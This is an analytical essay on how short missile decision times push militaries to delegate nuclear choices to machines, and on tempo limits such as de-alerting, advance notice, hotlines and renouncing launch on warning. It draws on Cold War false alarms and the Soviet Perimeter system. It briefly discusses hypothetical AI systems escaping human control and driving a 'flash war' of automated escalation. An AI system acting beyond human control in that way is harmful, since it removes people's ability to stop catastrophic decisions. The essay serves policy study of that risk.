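# Slowing the Pace of Military Crises as an Alternative to Restricting AI

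## How short decision time pushes choices onto machines

Tempo is how fast events in a crisis or war force decisions. Long-range missiles made it a central problem of nuclear strategy. A bomber needed hours to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, while a missile needs about half an hour, and leaders who wanted to respond before it landed had to detect it, believe the warning, confer and give orders in that time. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the problem more acute, because computers can now sort sensor data, judge threats and propose responses much faster than a staff of officers can. Armed forces that cannot keep up with events have an obvious reason to hand decisions to machines. They can do this openly, when a commander lets a machine decide, or in a hidden way, when a commander approves a machine's output without really reviewing it.

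Governments that want to delegate less to machines can adopt a restriction on AI, meaning a rule about what a machine may decide, such as a pledge that a human must authorise any use of nuclear weapons. Or they can agree with their rivals on a tempo limit, a measure that gives both sides more time through changes to weapons, distances, notice or communication rather than software. Rivals have negotiated and argued over tempo limits since the Cold War, mostly for nuclear weapons and mostly without considering AI. That record is the best evidence available on whether slowing a crisis could achieve some of what people now want from rules for machines.

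### The loop between speed and delegation

The case for slowing crises rests on a feedback loop. Faster weapons and faster analysis of sensor data shorten decision time, which is the minutes or hours a leader has between a credible warning and the last moment a response is possible. A government with less decision time has more reason to automate whatever its people do slowly. Automation lets its forces react sooner, which leaves the rival's leaders less time and gives them the same reason to automate.

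Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) gave an early version of this argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. They took the phrase "machine speed" from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected algorithms to drive armed conflict faster than people could decide. They also noted that some Chinese scholars were already writing of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which action outruns human decision-making. They worried that leaders of a nuclear-armed state who feared being disarmed by an adversary before they could respond might automate more of the launch process, put weapons on higher alert, authorise field commanders in advance to fire, or plan to strike first. They added in a footnote that faster reaction can benefit one side, by strengthening deterrence and giving its leaders more time, and still do harm once both sides have it. Any bargain would depend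 on this point, which they linked to the "premium on haste" that the strategist Thomas Schelling had described in 1966.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI speeds up war and faster war makes AI more necessary, until people can no longer assess the battlefield and have to cede decisions to machines. They feared a "flash war", a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks too quick for anyone to stop. They also explained why a government might knowingly accept this danger. In their illustrative example, commanders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI and a 99 percent chance of losing the war without it. Using the AI is then rational for each side on its own but possibly disastrous for everyone, so one side's restraint is hard to sustain without the other's.

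Both papers were written at an earlier stage of the technology. Horowitz and colleagues mostly used "autonomous systems" to mean software that follows hand-written rules, and they thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead the way in putting machine learning into nuclear operations. By September 2026, Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into their conventional and nuclear command systems to gain what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage".

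Nobody has observed the whole loop between two nuclear powers, so the argument depends on evidence for its separate steps. On the step from fear to automation, Horowitz and colleagues expected the states least sure of their ability to retaliate to accept the most risk, since they would lose the most by responding slowly. The Soviet Perimeter system, a semi-automatic arrangement for ordering retaliation after a strike on the leadership, fits that expectation. So does their account of China, whose officials worried more about missing a real attack than about believing in a false one, and were investing in AI decision aids partly for that reason. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the mechanism is plausible. It implies that states should be less inclined to delegate decisions to machines if they have a survivable force (nuclear weapons that would outlast a first strike and could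 still retaliate).

AI may erode that protection too. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Arms Control Association, 2024) predicts that mobile missile launchers will become easier to find as drone swarms and data analysis improve. A state that relies on such launchers might respond by putting more warheads on missiles that it can fire on warning. That would leave its rival with less time to decide as well.

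Automation can also give leaders more time to decide, a possibility Horowitz and colleagues took as seriously as the danger. Modern sensors produce more data than operators can read. Software that sorts the data could show leaders early on that no surprise attack was under way, and if both sides knew it could do this, neither would have much reason to try one. Automating the launch sequence also lets a president wait longer before giving an order, because the missiles can leave sooner after it. But it leaves fewer steps, and so fewer safeguards, between a mistake and a launch.

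Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that AI warning systems still save time once their output is checked. A system with excellent average accuracy can still be wrong on the one occasion that matters. It can make errors that no human observer would make, and its operators may be unable to see why it reached its answer. Anyone about to act on its output in a nuclear crisis therefore ought to verify it, which may take as long as the time saved, or longer. This objection is strong for software that judges whether an attack is real, but much weaker for software that only carries messages. A leader could skip the check to save time, but would then be delegating the judgment to the machine.

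### Decision time as a subtraction

For a missile attack, decision time is what remains of the flight after a series of deductions:

*decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conferring + transmission of orders)*

Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and crews in warning centres assess whether the signals amount to one. Transmission covers sending the order and the launch itself. For the conferring stage, the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a "decision conference" in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, would help to authenticate the president's orders and make sure that the president understood what a launch would mean. The president needs nobody's agreement and picks from prepared war plans or, if time permits, asks for a new one, so a shortage of time also narrows the choice of responses.

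Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* estimates that a Russian intercontinental missile would reach the United States in just under 30 minutes. The US launch process takes 2 minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for missiles on submarines, which leaves 28 or 18 minutes for everything else. After warning crews and commanders have finished their work, the president has at most 12 minutes to decide. Lewis's separate timeline in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives the president much less of the same half hour, "at best 2-3 minutes".

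Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a successful launch. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, published a declassified 1975 RAND Corporation study in which Minuteman missiles reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. A planner who wants the missiles well clear of their silos before the first warhead arrives has to deduct seven minutes instead of two.

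| Minutes left | Flight of about 30 minutes | Flight of about 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2-minute launch process for land-based missiles (Brown and Lewis) | 28 | 8 |
| If the missiles must reach high altitude, 7 minutes after the decision (National Security Archive) | 23 | 3 |
| For the president alone | 2 to 12 | None, if the other steps take as long as they do in a 30-minute flight |

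A missile launched from a submarine near an enemy's coast, or from a neighbouring country, can arrive in about ten minutes. Even on the more generous estimate, everything other than the president's own deliberation takes 18 minutes of a 30-minute flight. Sensors may detect a closer missile sooner, but the telephone calls and briefings take just as long. At its usual pace, the procedure would end about eight minutes after the warheads landed, even with no time for deliberation.

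Theodore Postol (2022), a physicist who studies missile warning, estimates that Russian leaders would have about seven to eight minutes of radar warning against US submarine missiles, a third to a quarter of what American leaders would have. If launching Russia's missiles took two minutes, as it does for American land-based missiles, five or six minutes would remain to assess the warning, confer and decide. If Russia's missiles also had to reach high altitude before the US warheads arrived, at most one minute would remain. These remaining times are only a rough guide because they combine a Russian warning time with American launch times.

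Because the deductions stay roughly fixed, decision time changes proportionally more than flight time. On the generous estimate, shortening a 30-minute flight by ten minutes cuts the president's decision time from 12 minutes to 2, and lengthening the flight by ten minutes raises decision time to 22. This is the arithmetical case for tempo limits, since a modest change in where missiles are positioned can greatly change how long the president has to decide.

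When the steps in a decision take longer than the time available, people drop or shorten a step, and they were doing so long before modern AI. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US instruction that required warnings of attack on North America to be accurate and unambiguous. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, commanders had adopted a different standard, "assured" warning, which put speed ahead of certainty even though that meant more false reports. That tradeoff is sensible for troops who need to take cover, but it would be frightening for a president considering nuclear retaliation.

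The US Strategic Air Command preferred to fire on warning because Soviet submarine missiles might hit its silos. A command history from 1968, also in the National Security Archive collection, describes this as "the best military answer". Delegating a decision to a machine is therefore one of several ways to cope with having too few minutes to make it. A government might instead accept a lower standard of proof or give its commanders standing authorisation.

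This time pressure applies only to a government that wants to be able to fire before the warheads land. That option is usually called launch on warning, though the preferred official US term is "launch under attack". Leaders who trust their forces to survive an attack can wait. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) accepted this point in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress had requested, and recommended making forces and their communications more survivable. They also recommended better warning and better-prepared advisers, but advised against giving up the option of a prompt launch, which they believed strengthens deterrence. The United States could make every improvement they proposed on its own. They also cautioned that haste is only one cause of bad decisions, and that more time would not cure groupthink or faulty assumptions.

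### Imposed and chosen scarcity

An incoming missile gives the people under attack a deadline they did not choose. In other cases, a force sets its own deadline because it expects to gain by moving faster. Amoroso and colleagues call these "inherent" and "induced" scarcity of time. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning. Their example of induced scarcity is the Israeli military's reported use of AI to list bombing targets in Gaza, where commanders pressed human reviewers to keep pace with the software. "Imposed" and "chosen" are plainer names, and they make clear who would have to act to reduce the time pressure.

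Amoroso and colleagues distinguish imposed from chosen scarcity of decision time and argue for firmer human control over AI in both settings. The distinction also affects what rivals could agree on. When scarcity is imposed, each side's weapons reduce the other's decision time, so both could agree to move their missiles back and give each other's leaders more minutes. When scarcity is chosen, the faster force regards its speed as an asset. A rival that asks it to slow down is seeking a concession and cannot offer more decision time in return, because the rival did not cause the shortage.

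Chosen speed and imposed time pressure are hard to separate in practice, because when one force speeds up, its opponent has less time to decide. Once both have sped up and neither has gained by it, they are in the position that Horowitz and colleagues described in their footnote, and both might be better off slower. But they would have to agree that they had reached that position. A government that believes it is ahead in military AI has little reason to agree, and governments that speak of "decision advantage" hope to be ahead. The case for a bargain is therefore clearest where geography and missile flight times leave little time to decide, and weaker for proposals to slow AI-assisted targeting or drone warfare.

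### Restrictions on AI and limits on tempo

The most common restriction on AI is the promise to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, and points out that states have not agreed on definitions or a way to hold one another to it. Klare and Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association, similarly complained that it lacked detail on how nuclear powers would implement it.

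Diplomats could fix vague wording in a promise not to automate, but two other problems are harder to solve. The first is that the promise would not give people more time, and a person with two minutes to decide may do little more than approve what is on the screen. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues recount that humans held the final authority to fire in both cases, but trusted an automated system that was wrong. The second problem is that it is hard to show an adversary what software does. Horowitz and colleagues noted this about threats of automatic retaliation, which a state could not easily prove it had set up. A state would have the same trouble proving that it had kept a promise not to automate.

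Outsiders have a better chance of observing what tempo limits cover, such as where a missile stands or whether a call came before an exercise, than what AI restrictions cover. But tempo limits leave every army free to delegate as much as it likes to machines. Extra time reduces delegation only where lack of time was the reason for it, and commanders may also delegate to save staff or to handle more data than people can read. Tempo limits and AI restrictions therefore work better together than as substitutes. Kimball recommends both a binding commitment to human control and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

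Tempo limits come in four kinds, and each enters the subtraction at a different place.

Physical delay means making weapons slower to use. Reversible changes that lengthen the time between a launch order and the launch are usually called de-alerting. The options Brown and Lewis list range from pinning open a safety switch in a missile silo to storing warheads away from their missiles. Delay lengthens the owner's launch process, so an owner that still plans to fire on warning has less time to decide. The rival benefits because it can expect the owner to need hours of preparation before any attack. Physical delay therefore suits governments that adopt it together and are prepared to wait out an attack.

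Missiles take longer to arrive when they are launched from farther away, so keeping nuclear missiles out of a region lengthens their flight time. States can apply the same idea to ships and aircraft by agreeing to keep them apart. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, has included safe distances between US and Russian craft in a list of steps to reduce nuclear risk.

Advance notice of a military exercise lets officers assess it before it begins. If they learned of it weeks earlier, they do not have to work out in an hour whether the tanks on the road are the start of a war. NTI's list includes lowering the thresholds for notifying and observing exercises, so that smaller ones would be covered.

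Communication shortens assessment during the crisis by letting leaders or officers ask what is happening. Hotlines do this, as would the contacts between the US and Russian militaries that NTI wants restored. Many notice and communication measures are also confidence-building measures, a diplomatic term for steps, usually non-binding, that make intentions clearer without limiting forces.

### Feasible, verifiable, durable

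A tempo limit is feasible if rivals would accept it, but the same delay can burden them unequally. A state with many submarines at sea loses little by slowing its land-based missiles, while a state whose land-based missiles are most of its arsenal may feel that it has been asked to disarm. Domestic resistance also matters. For example, Chambers and colleagues wanted to relieve the pressure on the president but would not give up prompt launch.

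A tempo limit is verifiable if each side can detect the other's cheating soon enough to react before the cheater's head start runs out. If restoring a missile to readiness takes two days, a satellite that passes every few hours may be enough. If it takes a minute, monthly inspections are far too slow. A limit can therefore be easy to verify in peacetime, when the question is whether the parties have complied so far, but nearly impossible to verify on the day one of them starts to undo it.

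A durable measure has to survive both a crisis, which may last only hours, and years of worsening relations. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely, and a measure that preserves it on ordinary days may undermine it in a crisis. If both sides have slowed their missiles, each may hurry to restore them before the other does. Relations can also worsen over years until governments stop renewing their agreements. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, and Kimball found no constructive American engagement with Moscow or Beijing on nuclear weapons in the months that followed. A hotline that nobody answers or a notice that nobody sends adds no time, and governments are most likely to let such arrangements lapse in the years when they most need them.

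## Launch on warning and the attempts to give it up

A leader willing to wait until the first warhead lands does not face the half-hour deadline. Giving up launch on warning could therefore free more decision time than moving missiles back or improving hotlines, and a government could do it alone by changing its plans. American and Russian officials have discussed giving it up for decades, but both countries keep the option. China did without it for most of its nuclear history and is now acquiring it.

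### Why governments keep the option

Missiles in silos cannot move, and an enemy knows where they are. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, explained why this vulnerability worried Russia more than the United States. Russia had more warheads on each silo-based missile, so it would lose more warheads with each silo. Lack of money also kept most of its submarines in port and most of its mobile missiles in their garrisons, where they were easy to hit. Igor Sergeyev said in 1997, shortly before becoming defence minister, that Russia's land-based missile force was assigned more than 90 percent of the missions in a strike launched while enemy missiles were still in flight.

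Command posts may be easier to destroy than the weapons they control. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, but they would be of little use if nobody could send them orders. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command systems, centred his criticism of both superpowers on this weakness. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, summarised Blair's argument that each side spent heavily on weapons that could outlast an attack but not enough on the communications needed to direct them afterwards. Planners who doubted that they could organise retaliation after an attack had good reason to want to start it before the warheads landed.

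War plans added to the pressure. In an interview that Karas quotes, Lee Butler, a former head of US Strategic Command, recalled that planners had to work out how to destroy 80 percent of the adversary's nuclear forces. They realised they could not guarantee this if the president waited out an attack, so they designed a process that pushed the president towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. Karas saw little logic in this, because many of the targeted silos would be empty by the time American warheads reached them, and planners could hope to destroy only missiles the enemy had held in reserve. A plan to hit enemy missiles also makes the enemy more nervous, because a force that can do this in retaliation could do more damage in a surprise attack.

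The American and Russian terms for the option differ slightly. The Pentagon defines "launch under attack" as the president's execution of the war plan after sensors have reported a nuclear attack and before the first impact. Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces use *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, roughly a "retaliatory-meeting strike". According to the EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009), they define it as a response ordered after analysis of all reconnaissance and early-warning data, in which most of the force receives its orders and launches before the first impact. The Russian definition requires a wider body of evidence and a large launch that is finished, or nearly so, within the same few minutes. One Russian expert described the idea to the institute as neither first nor second.

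Neither definition commits a leader to fire. Ford argues that much of the public quarrel over "hair-trigger alert" comes from confusing an option with a policy. Officials are right that they have no policy of launching on warning, and critics are right that missiles can be launched within minutes. Blair replied that the distinction might not matter in a real warning. If waiting would wreck the war plan, a president would be under great pressure to use the option, whatever the official policy was.

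### Four false alarms

Early-warning sensors often pick up ambiguous signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 78 occasions in 1979 on which duty officers conferred about whether a detection was a threat to North America. If the danger seemed real, they called a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders. This happened four times between October 1979 and June 1980. The next step, a conference that included the president, had never been held.

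On 9 November 1979, the warning system's displays showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that it was convincing because it matched what officers would have expected from an attempt to destroy US command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It looked realistic because it was a simulation. Software for testing the computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that ran the warning system, had somehow fed an imaginary attack into the live displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Newspapers at the time reported that the alert lasted about six minutes. It ended because people checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launches.

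The best-known story from these alarms concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An aide, William Odom, woke him to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The story shows how close a false alarm came to reaching the president, but it is poor evidence of how long either alarm lasted.

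Hart and Goldwater reconstructed the June 1980 alarm in more detail. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's command post received a different warning. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, using evidence that no single display could have given them. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

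The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. Those messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see what it was transmitting. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already running. Three days later, engineers trying to find the fault reproduced it and set off the alert again.

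In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported a missile launched from the United States, then four more, apparently after mistaking sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flame of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. He later said that he had decided within about five minutes, partly because a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. Unlike the American officers, he had no second set of sensors to settle the matter at once, since ground radars would not see real missiles until later in their flight. He relied on his knowledge of what an attack should look like and his distrust of a new system. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be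 too strong, since Soviet leaders would still have had to decide how to respond, but a report of an attack would have left them very little time.

In January 1995 Russian radars correctly detected a rocket, but officers had to work out what it was. Norway had launched a scientific probe and had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the people watching the radars. Within minutes President Yeltsin learned that it might be an American submarine missile. According to Karas, Theodore Postol observed that the rocket was not heading for Russia but was on a path from which a nuclear explosion could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack, which makes the alarm easier to understand. After a few more minutes of tracking, the Russian military decided that the rocket was harmless, though nobody outside the Russian command knows how close Yeltsin came to believing it was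 a threat.

All four alarms ended within minutes, soon enough for a missile with a half-hour flight, but a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves much less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of one such missile off Oregon, after which Odom said he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". It also helped that the four alarms came in peacetime. Karas argues that officers who have no reason to expect a war are more likely to doubt an alarm, so these four successes are weak evidence of how the same people would behave in a crisis.

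People disagree about whether the record is reassuring. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in 1980, because people had caught the machine's mistake. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter much the same but warned him to expect more false alerts. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He thought warning systems were so complex, and their steps followed one another so quickly, that some errors would get past any safeguard. He noted that a close call can be evidence that the safeguards work or that the country has been lucky so far.

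The June 1980 alarm is the most instructive of the four for AI. The fault lay in a processed summary, and officers found it by comparing the summary with raw sensor data. Software that combines satellite and radar data into a single judgment would also produce a processed summary, and officers could catch its mistakes only if they still had the separate data and enough time to examine them. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, draws a similar lesson from 1983 and 1995. Machines can speed up detection, but leaders still have to work out what a detection means, and they may take visible precautions before they know.

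### Perimeter: delegating in order to wait

Soviet leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system. According to the National Security Archive, it became active only under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in silos.

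Horowitz, drawing on most accounts, describes a different process in which the system detected an attack and sought a response from the General Staff. If none came, it passed launch authority to local commanders and itself fired the rockets that carried the order. He adds that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The two versions differ on who sent the order to fire, which is the most important detail for the question of delegation. Russia has not released the documents that could settle it.

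Some people who knew the system saw it as a safety measure. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on it, told Nicholas Thompson for a 2009 *Wired* article that it was meant to restrain leaders who might otherwise act in haste. A leader who received an alarming but unclear warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, but if it was real, retaliation would follow even if everyone in the Kremlin was dead. The leader therefore didn't need to fire first to ensure retaliation.

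The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Perimeter replaces one kind of delegation with another. People get more time to judge whether an attack is real, while a machine or a few junior officers take over the decision to retaliate. Blair was uneasy about this trade. There is also little sign that Perimeter freed Soviet leaders from launch on warning in practice. Ford, drawing on Blair's research, reports that by 1988 the Soviet Union had acquired and exercised the ability to launch large forces on warning. Moscow seems to have wanted Perimeter more as an addition to a fast launch than as a replacement for it.

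Perimeter also shows why abolishing launch on warning might not reduce delegation to machines. A government that promises to wait out an attack has less use for a machine that judges warnings quickly, but more use for one that can retaliate after its leaders are dead. Whether it builds one depends on whether it trusts its leaders and communications to survive.

### American statements and the campaign for decision time

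The early critics of launch on warning included strategists with hawkish reputations. Albert Wohlstetter and Herman Kahn both warned against relying on it, and Kahn called doing so basically irresponsible. In 1973 Fred Iklé, a veteran arms control official, suggested that the superpowers jointly replace their fast missiles with weapons that could not be launched swiftly. Richard Perle, a hard-line official in the Reagan administration, told Congress in 1982 that a president should not have to make a launch decision in a few minutes.

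Later American policy statements reflected this dislike. In 1998 William Cohen, the defence secretary, wrote that the United States would not rely on launch on warning, though an adversary could never be sure that it would wait. In June 2013 the Pentagon summarised for Congress President Obama's new guidance on the use of nuclear weapons. Obama told planners to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, because a surprise disarming strike had become very unlikely, but also to keep the ability. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration again denied relying on launch under attack, and in the same passage promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

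These statements changed the emphasis of policy but kept the option of launching on warning. A stronger proposal is to retaliate only after a nuclear explosion has confirmed the attack. Karas discussed a version he called a "delayed second-strike policy", and in the 2000s the campaigners Alan Phillips and Steven Starr proposed a rule they called "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation". Such a rule would have made all four false alarms much less dangerous, because none of them involved a nuclear explosion. It would also require no changes to the missiles, so a president could adopt it by order, without a treaty.

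According to Karas, the military objected that weapons and command posts might not survive the wait, and that planners would lose the chance to limit damage by hitting enemy missiles early. Some officers also feared that people would confuse the rule with a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Karas thought the two were separate, because a government could refuse to act on a radar warning and still keep the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion.

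Sam Nunn, a former US senator, and NTI, the organisation he co-founded, have run the most persistent campaign. In January 2007 Nunn joined George Shultz, William Perry and Henry Kissinger in a newspaper article proposing steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. The first step was to change the posture of deployed weapons to increase warning time. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, which Andreasen wrote for NTI and addressed to the Biden administration, set out a programme whose central aim was to give leaders more time to decide. Its measures included taking missiles off prompt launch, holding talks between military commanders and banning cyberattacks against warning systems.

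Andreasen wanted every nuclear-armed state to conduct a "failsafe" review, an internal search for weaknesses in its command system and for ways to give its leaders more time. Any government can start one alone. Taking missiles off prompt launch, which he also proposed, is harder and needs a partner. NTI acknowledged that Russia depends more than the United States on land-based missiles, so even a partial reduction might require American concessions on submarines, which are more difficult to verify.

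### Deterrence and the problem of checking a promise

Defenders of the option to launch on warning argue that it makes a deliberate attack less likely, because an enemy considering a disarming strike has to allow for its warheads landing on empty silos. US Strategic Command has said that missiles that can respond rapidly complicate an opponent's planning for a pre-emptive strike. Some go further and claim that the danger itself is useful. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian general and missile specialist whom Karas quotes, accepted that the risk of a wrong decision rises sharply as a crisis worsens, but argued that this is why the threat of a launch on warning discourages states from letting a crisis grow.

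Dvorkin's argument depends on leaders noticing the risk early enough to back away from it. It doesn't apply to a sudden malfunction, such as a chip failing at 2:26 in the morning. The narrower claim about empty silos is harder to dismiss, but it matters most where an attack could otherwise destroy nearly all of a country's nuclear forces. An attacker who destroyed every American silo would still face the submarines at sea. Kahn doubted that the threat to launch on warning deterred much even in his day, because an enemy might find a way to deceive the warning system or might not believe that a president would act on a signal that could be an error.

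A promise not to launch on warning would also be almost impossible to check. An outsider can see some signs that a state is acquiring the option, such as new warning satellites or an exercise in which several missiles leave in quick succession. A decision not to use the option would not be visible, because the satellites would still be useful for other purposes and the missiles could still fire within minutes. The promise would exist only in orders that a leader could change during a crisis. Moscow made a similar pledge for many years, promising not to use nuclear weapons first. Karas notes that Americans generally disbelieved it, that some Russians later admitted it had been meaningless, and that Russia withdrew it when its conventional forces declined.

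However, verification matters less for a promise not to launch on warning than for most arms agreements. A state that secretly kept the option to launch on warning would gain nothing unless its rival attacked, whereas a state that secretly put stored warheads back on its missiles would gain a head start over a rival that had kept its word. Neither side would have to rush to abandon the promise in a crisis for fear that the other would do so first.

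The same feature answers part of the defenders' case. If nobody can verify the promise, an attacker still has to plan for the possibility that the silos will be empty, so most of the deterrent effect remains. Cohen's 1998 formula was reasonable because it tried to disavow launch on warning while keeping that effect. But an unverifiable promise gives the rival little reassurance. Karas pointed out that a declaration of intent does not reduce a state's ability to carry out a disarming first strike, so the other side would still feel pressure to launch quickly. He thought a pledge would mean more if the state also gave up the weapons best suited to destroying silos, a step that outsiders could observe.

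A no-launch-on-warning pledge is therefore worth making mainly for its effect at home. It gives a government's own leaders permission to wait, and planners a reason to stop writing plans that leave those leaders worse off if they wait. The EastWest Institute reached a related conclusion from its talks with American and Russian experts. It argued that focusing too much on verifying technical measures had given opponents an easy objection, and that governments should treat the issue as a change of doctrine, towards forces meant only for retaliation.

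### Postures in 2025 and 2026

That change has not happened. The United States still keeps land-based missiles on continuous alert and retains the option to launch under attack, though it denies relying on that option. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, permits but does not require a nuclear launch on warning when there is reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies.

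China's nuclear posture is changing the most. For decades it kept its forces at low readiness, and its older silo-based missiles stood without fuel or warheads. The prevailing explanation was that Beijing saw nuclear weapons as political instruments and could tolerate some vulnerability, though some experts told the EastWest Institute in 2009 that a small number of missiles were already on continuous alert.

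According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", which means launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the report. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch, and in December 2024 it fired several missiles in quick succession from a training centre. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed a missile that the Federation of American Scientists has identified as probably a silo-based version of the DF-31B.

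If the satellite figures are right, an alert would reach Chinese commanders with about 26 minutes left of a 30-minute flight, or about six minutes of a ten-minute one. They would still have to confirm it, confer and transmit orders. Beijing has not described its plans in these terms. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* quotes an official Chinese paper that mentions improving early warning, "rapid response" and the survivability of nuclear forces, but notes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Still, satellites, radars and loaded silos give Chinese leaders the means to launch on warning, whether or not they have decided to rely on it.

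### Survivable forces and the appetite for risk with AI

A government can gain decision time without an agreement by making its forces and command system harder to destroy. Karas listed ways to do this, including sending more submarines to sea and adding spare communication channels and mobile command posts. Ford made survivable command systems the core of his proposal. He argued that they would give leaders a real option to ride out an attack, even with no change to missiles on alert. He also recommended missile defences, which are a more doubtful choice. A rival may want to launch sooner if it fears that defences would stop whatever missiles it had left after a first strike against it.

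Horowitz applies the same reasoning to AI, building on the argument he made with colleagues in 2019 about states that doubt their ability to retaliate. He claims that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways that allow escalation at machine speed. If he is right, survivable forces reduce some of the risks that a restriction on AI would address, and a state can build them without its rivals' agreement.

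He thinks the danger is greatest early in the life of a technology, when people believe that it works better than it does and stop looking for its errors. Warning software is especially prone to this problem because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers have to use simulated data. The software may fail when reality differs from the simulation. A government confident that it could retaliate after an attack would have a reason to wait until it understood the technology better.

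Horowitz calls the link between confidence and risk-taking an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer. Some existing evidence is consistent with such a link. The United States has a large submarine force, and its officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI at the centre of nuclear operations. Russia, which feels weaker in conventional forces, has pursued a nuclear-armed underwater drone and has speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear force, and needed several days' notice to fire when the EastWest Institute reviewed its posture in 2009. In 2022 it joined the United States and France in promising human control over nuclear use.

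Horowitz offers another possible explanation for the Russian case. Autocratic leaders often distrust their own officers and may welcome machines that will not disobey. If that is Russia's motive, a more survivable force would not make it more cautious about AI. Russia and the United States differ in regime and in confidence that their forces would survive an attack, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

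China is a harder case for the theory. When its arsenal was small and vulnerable, it kept its missiles at low readiness and accepted the risk of a slow response. It is now acquiring launch on warning while its arsenal grows and its missiles become harder to destroy. In November 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons. China's move to launch on warning does not refute Horowitz, whose claim is about AI rather than alert levels. But launch on warning is one of the main sources of the time pressure that makes automation attractive, and China is adding that pressure as its forces improve. Chinese leaders may feel less secure than the number of their missiles suggests, because American sensors and missile defences are improving too. That would fit the theory, but outsiders would then have to infer China's confidence from the behaviour that confidence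 is supposed to explain.

The United States has probably had the most survivable nuclear force in the world for decades, yet it has kept the option to launch under attack throughout. Survivable forces remove the strongest reason for firing early, but not the war plans or the belief that a fast launch deters. At most, the evidence supports the view that confidence in retaliation allows a government to forgo a fast launch if it chooses to.

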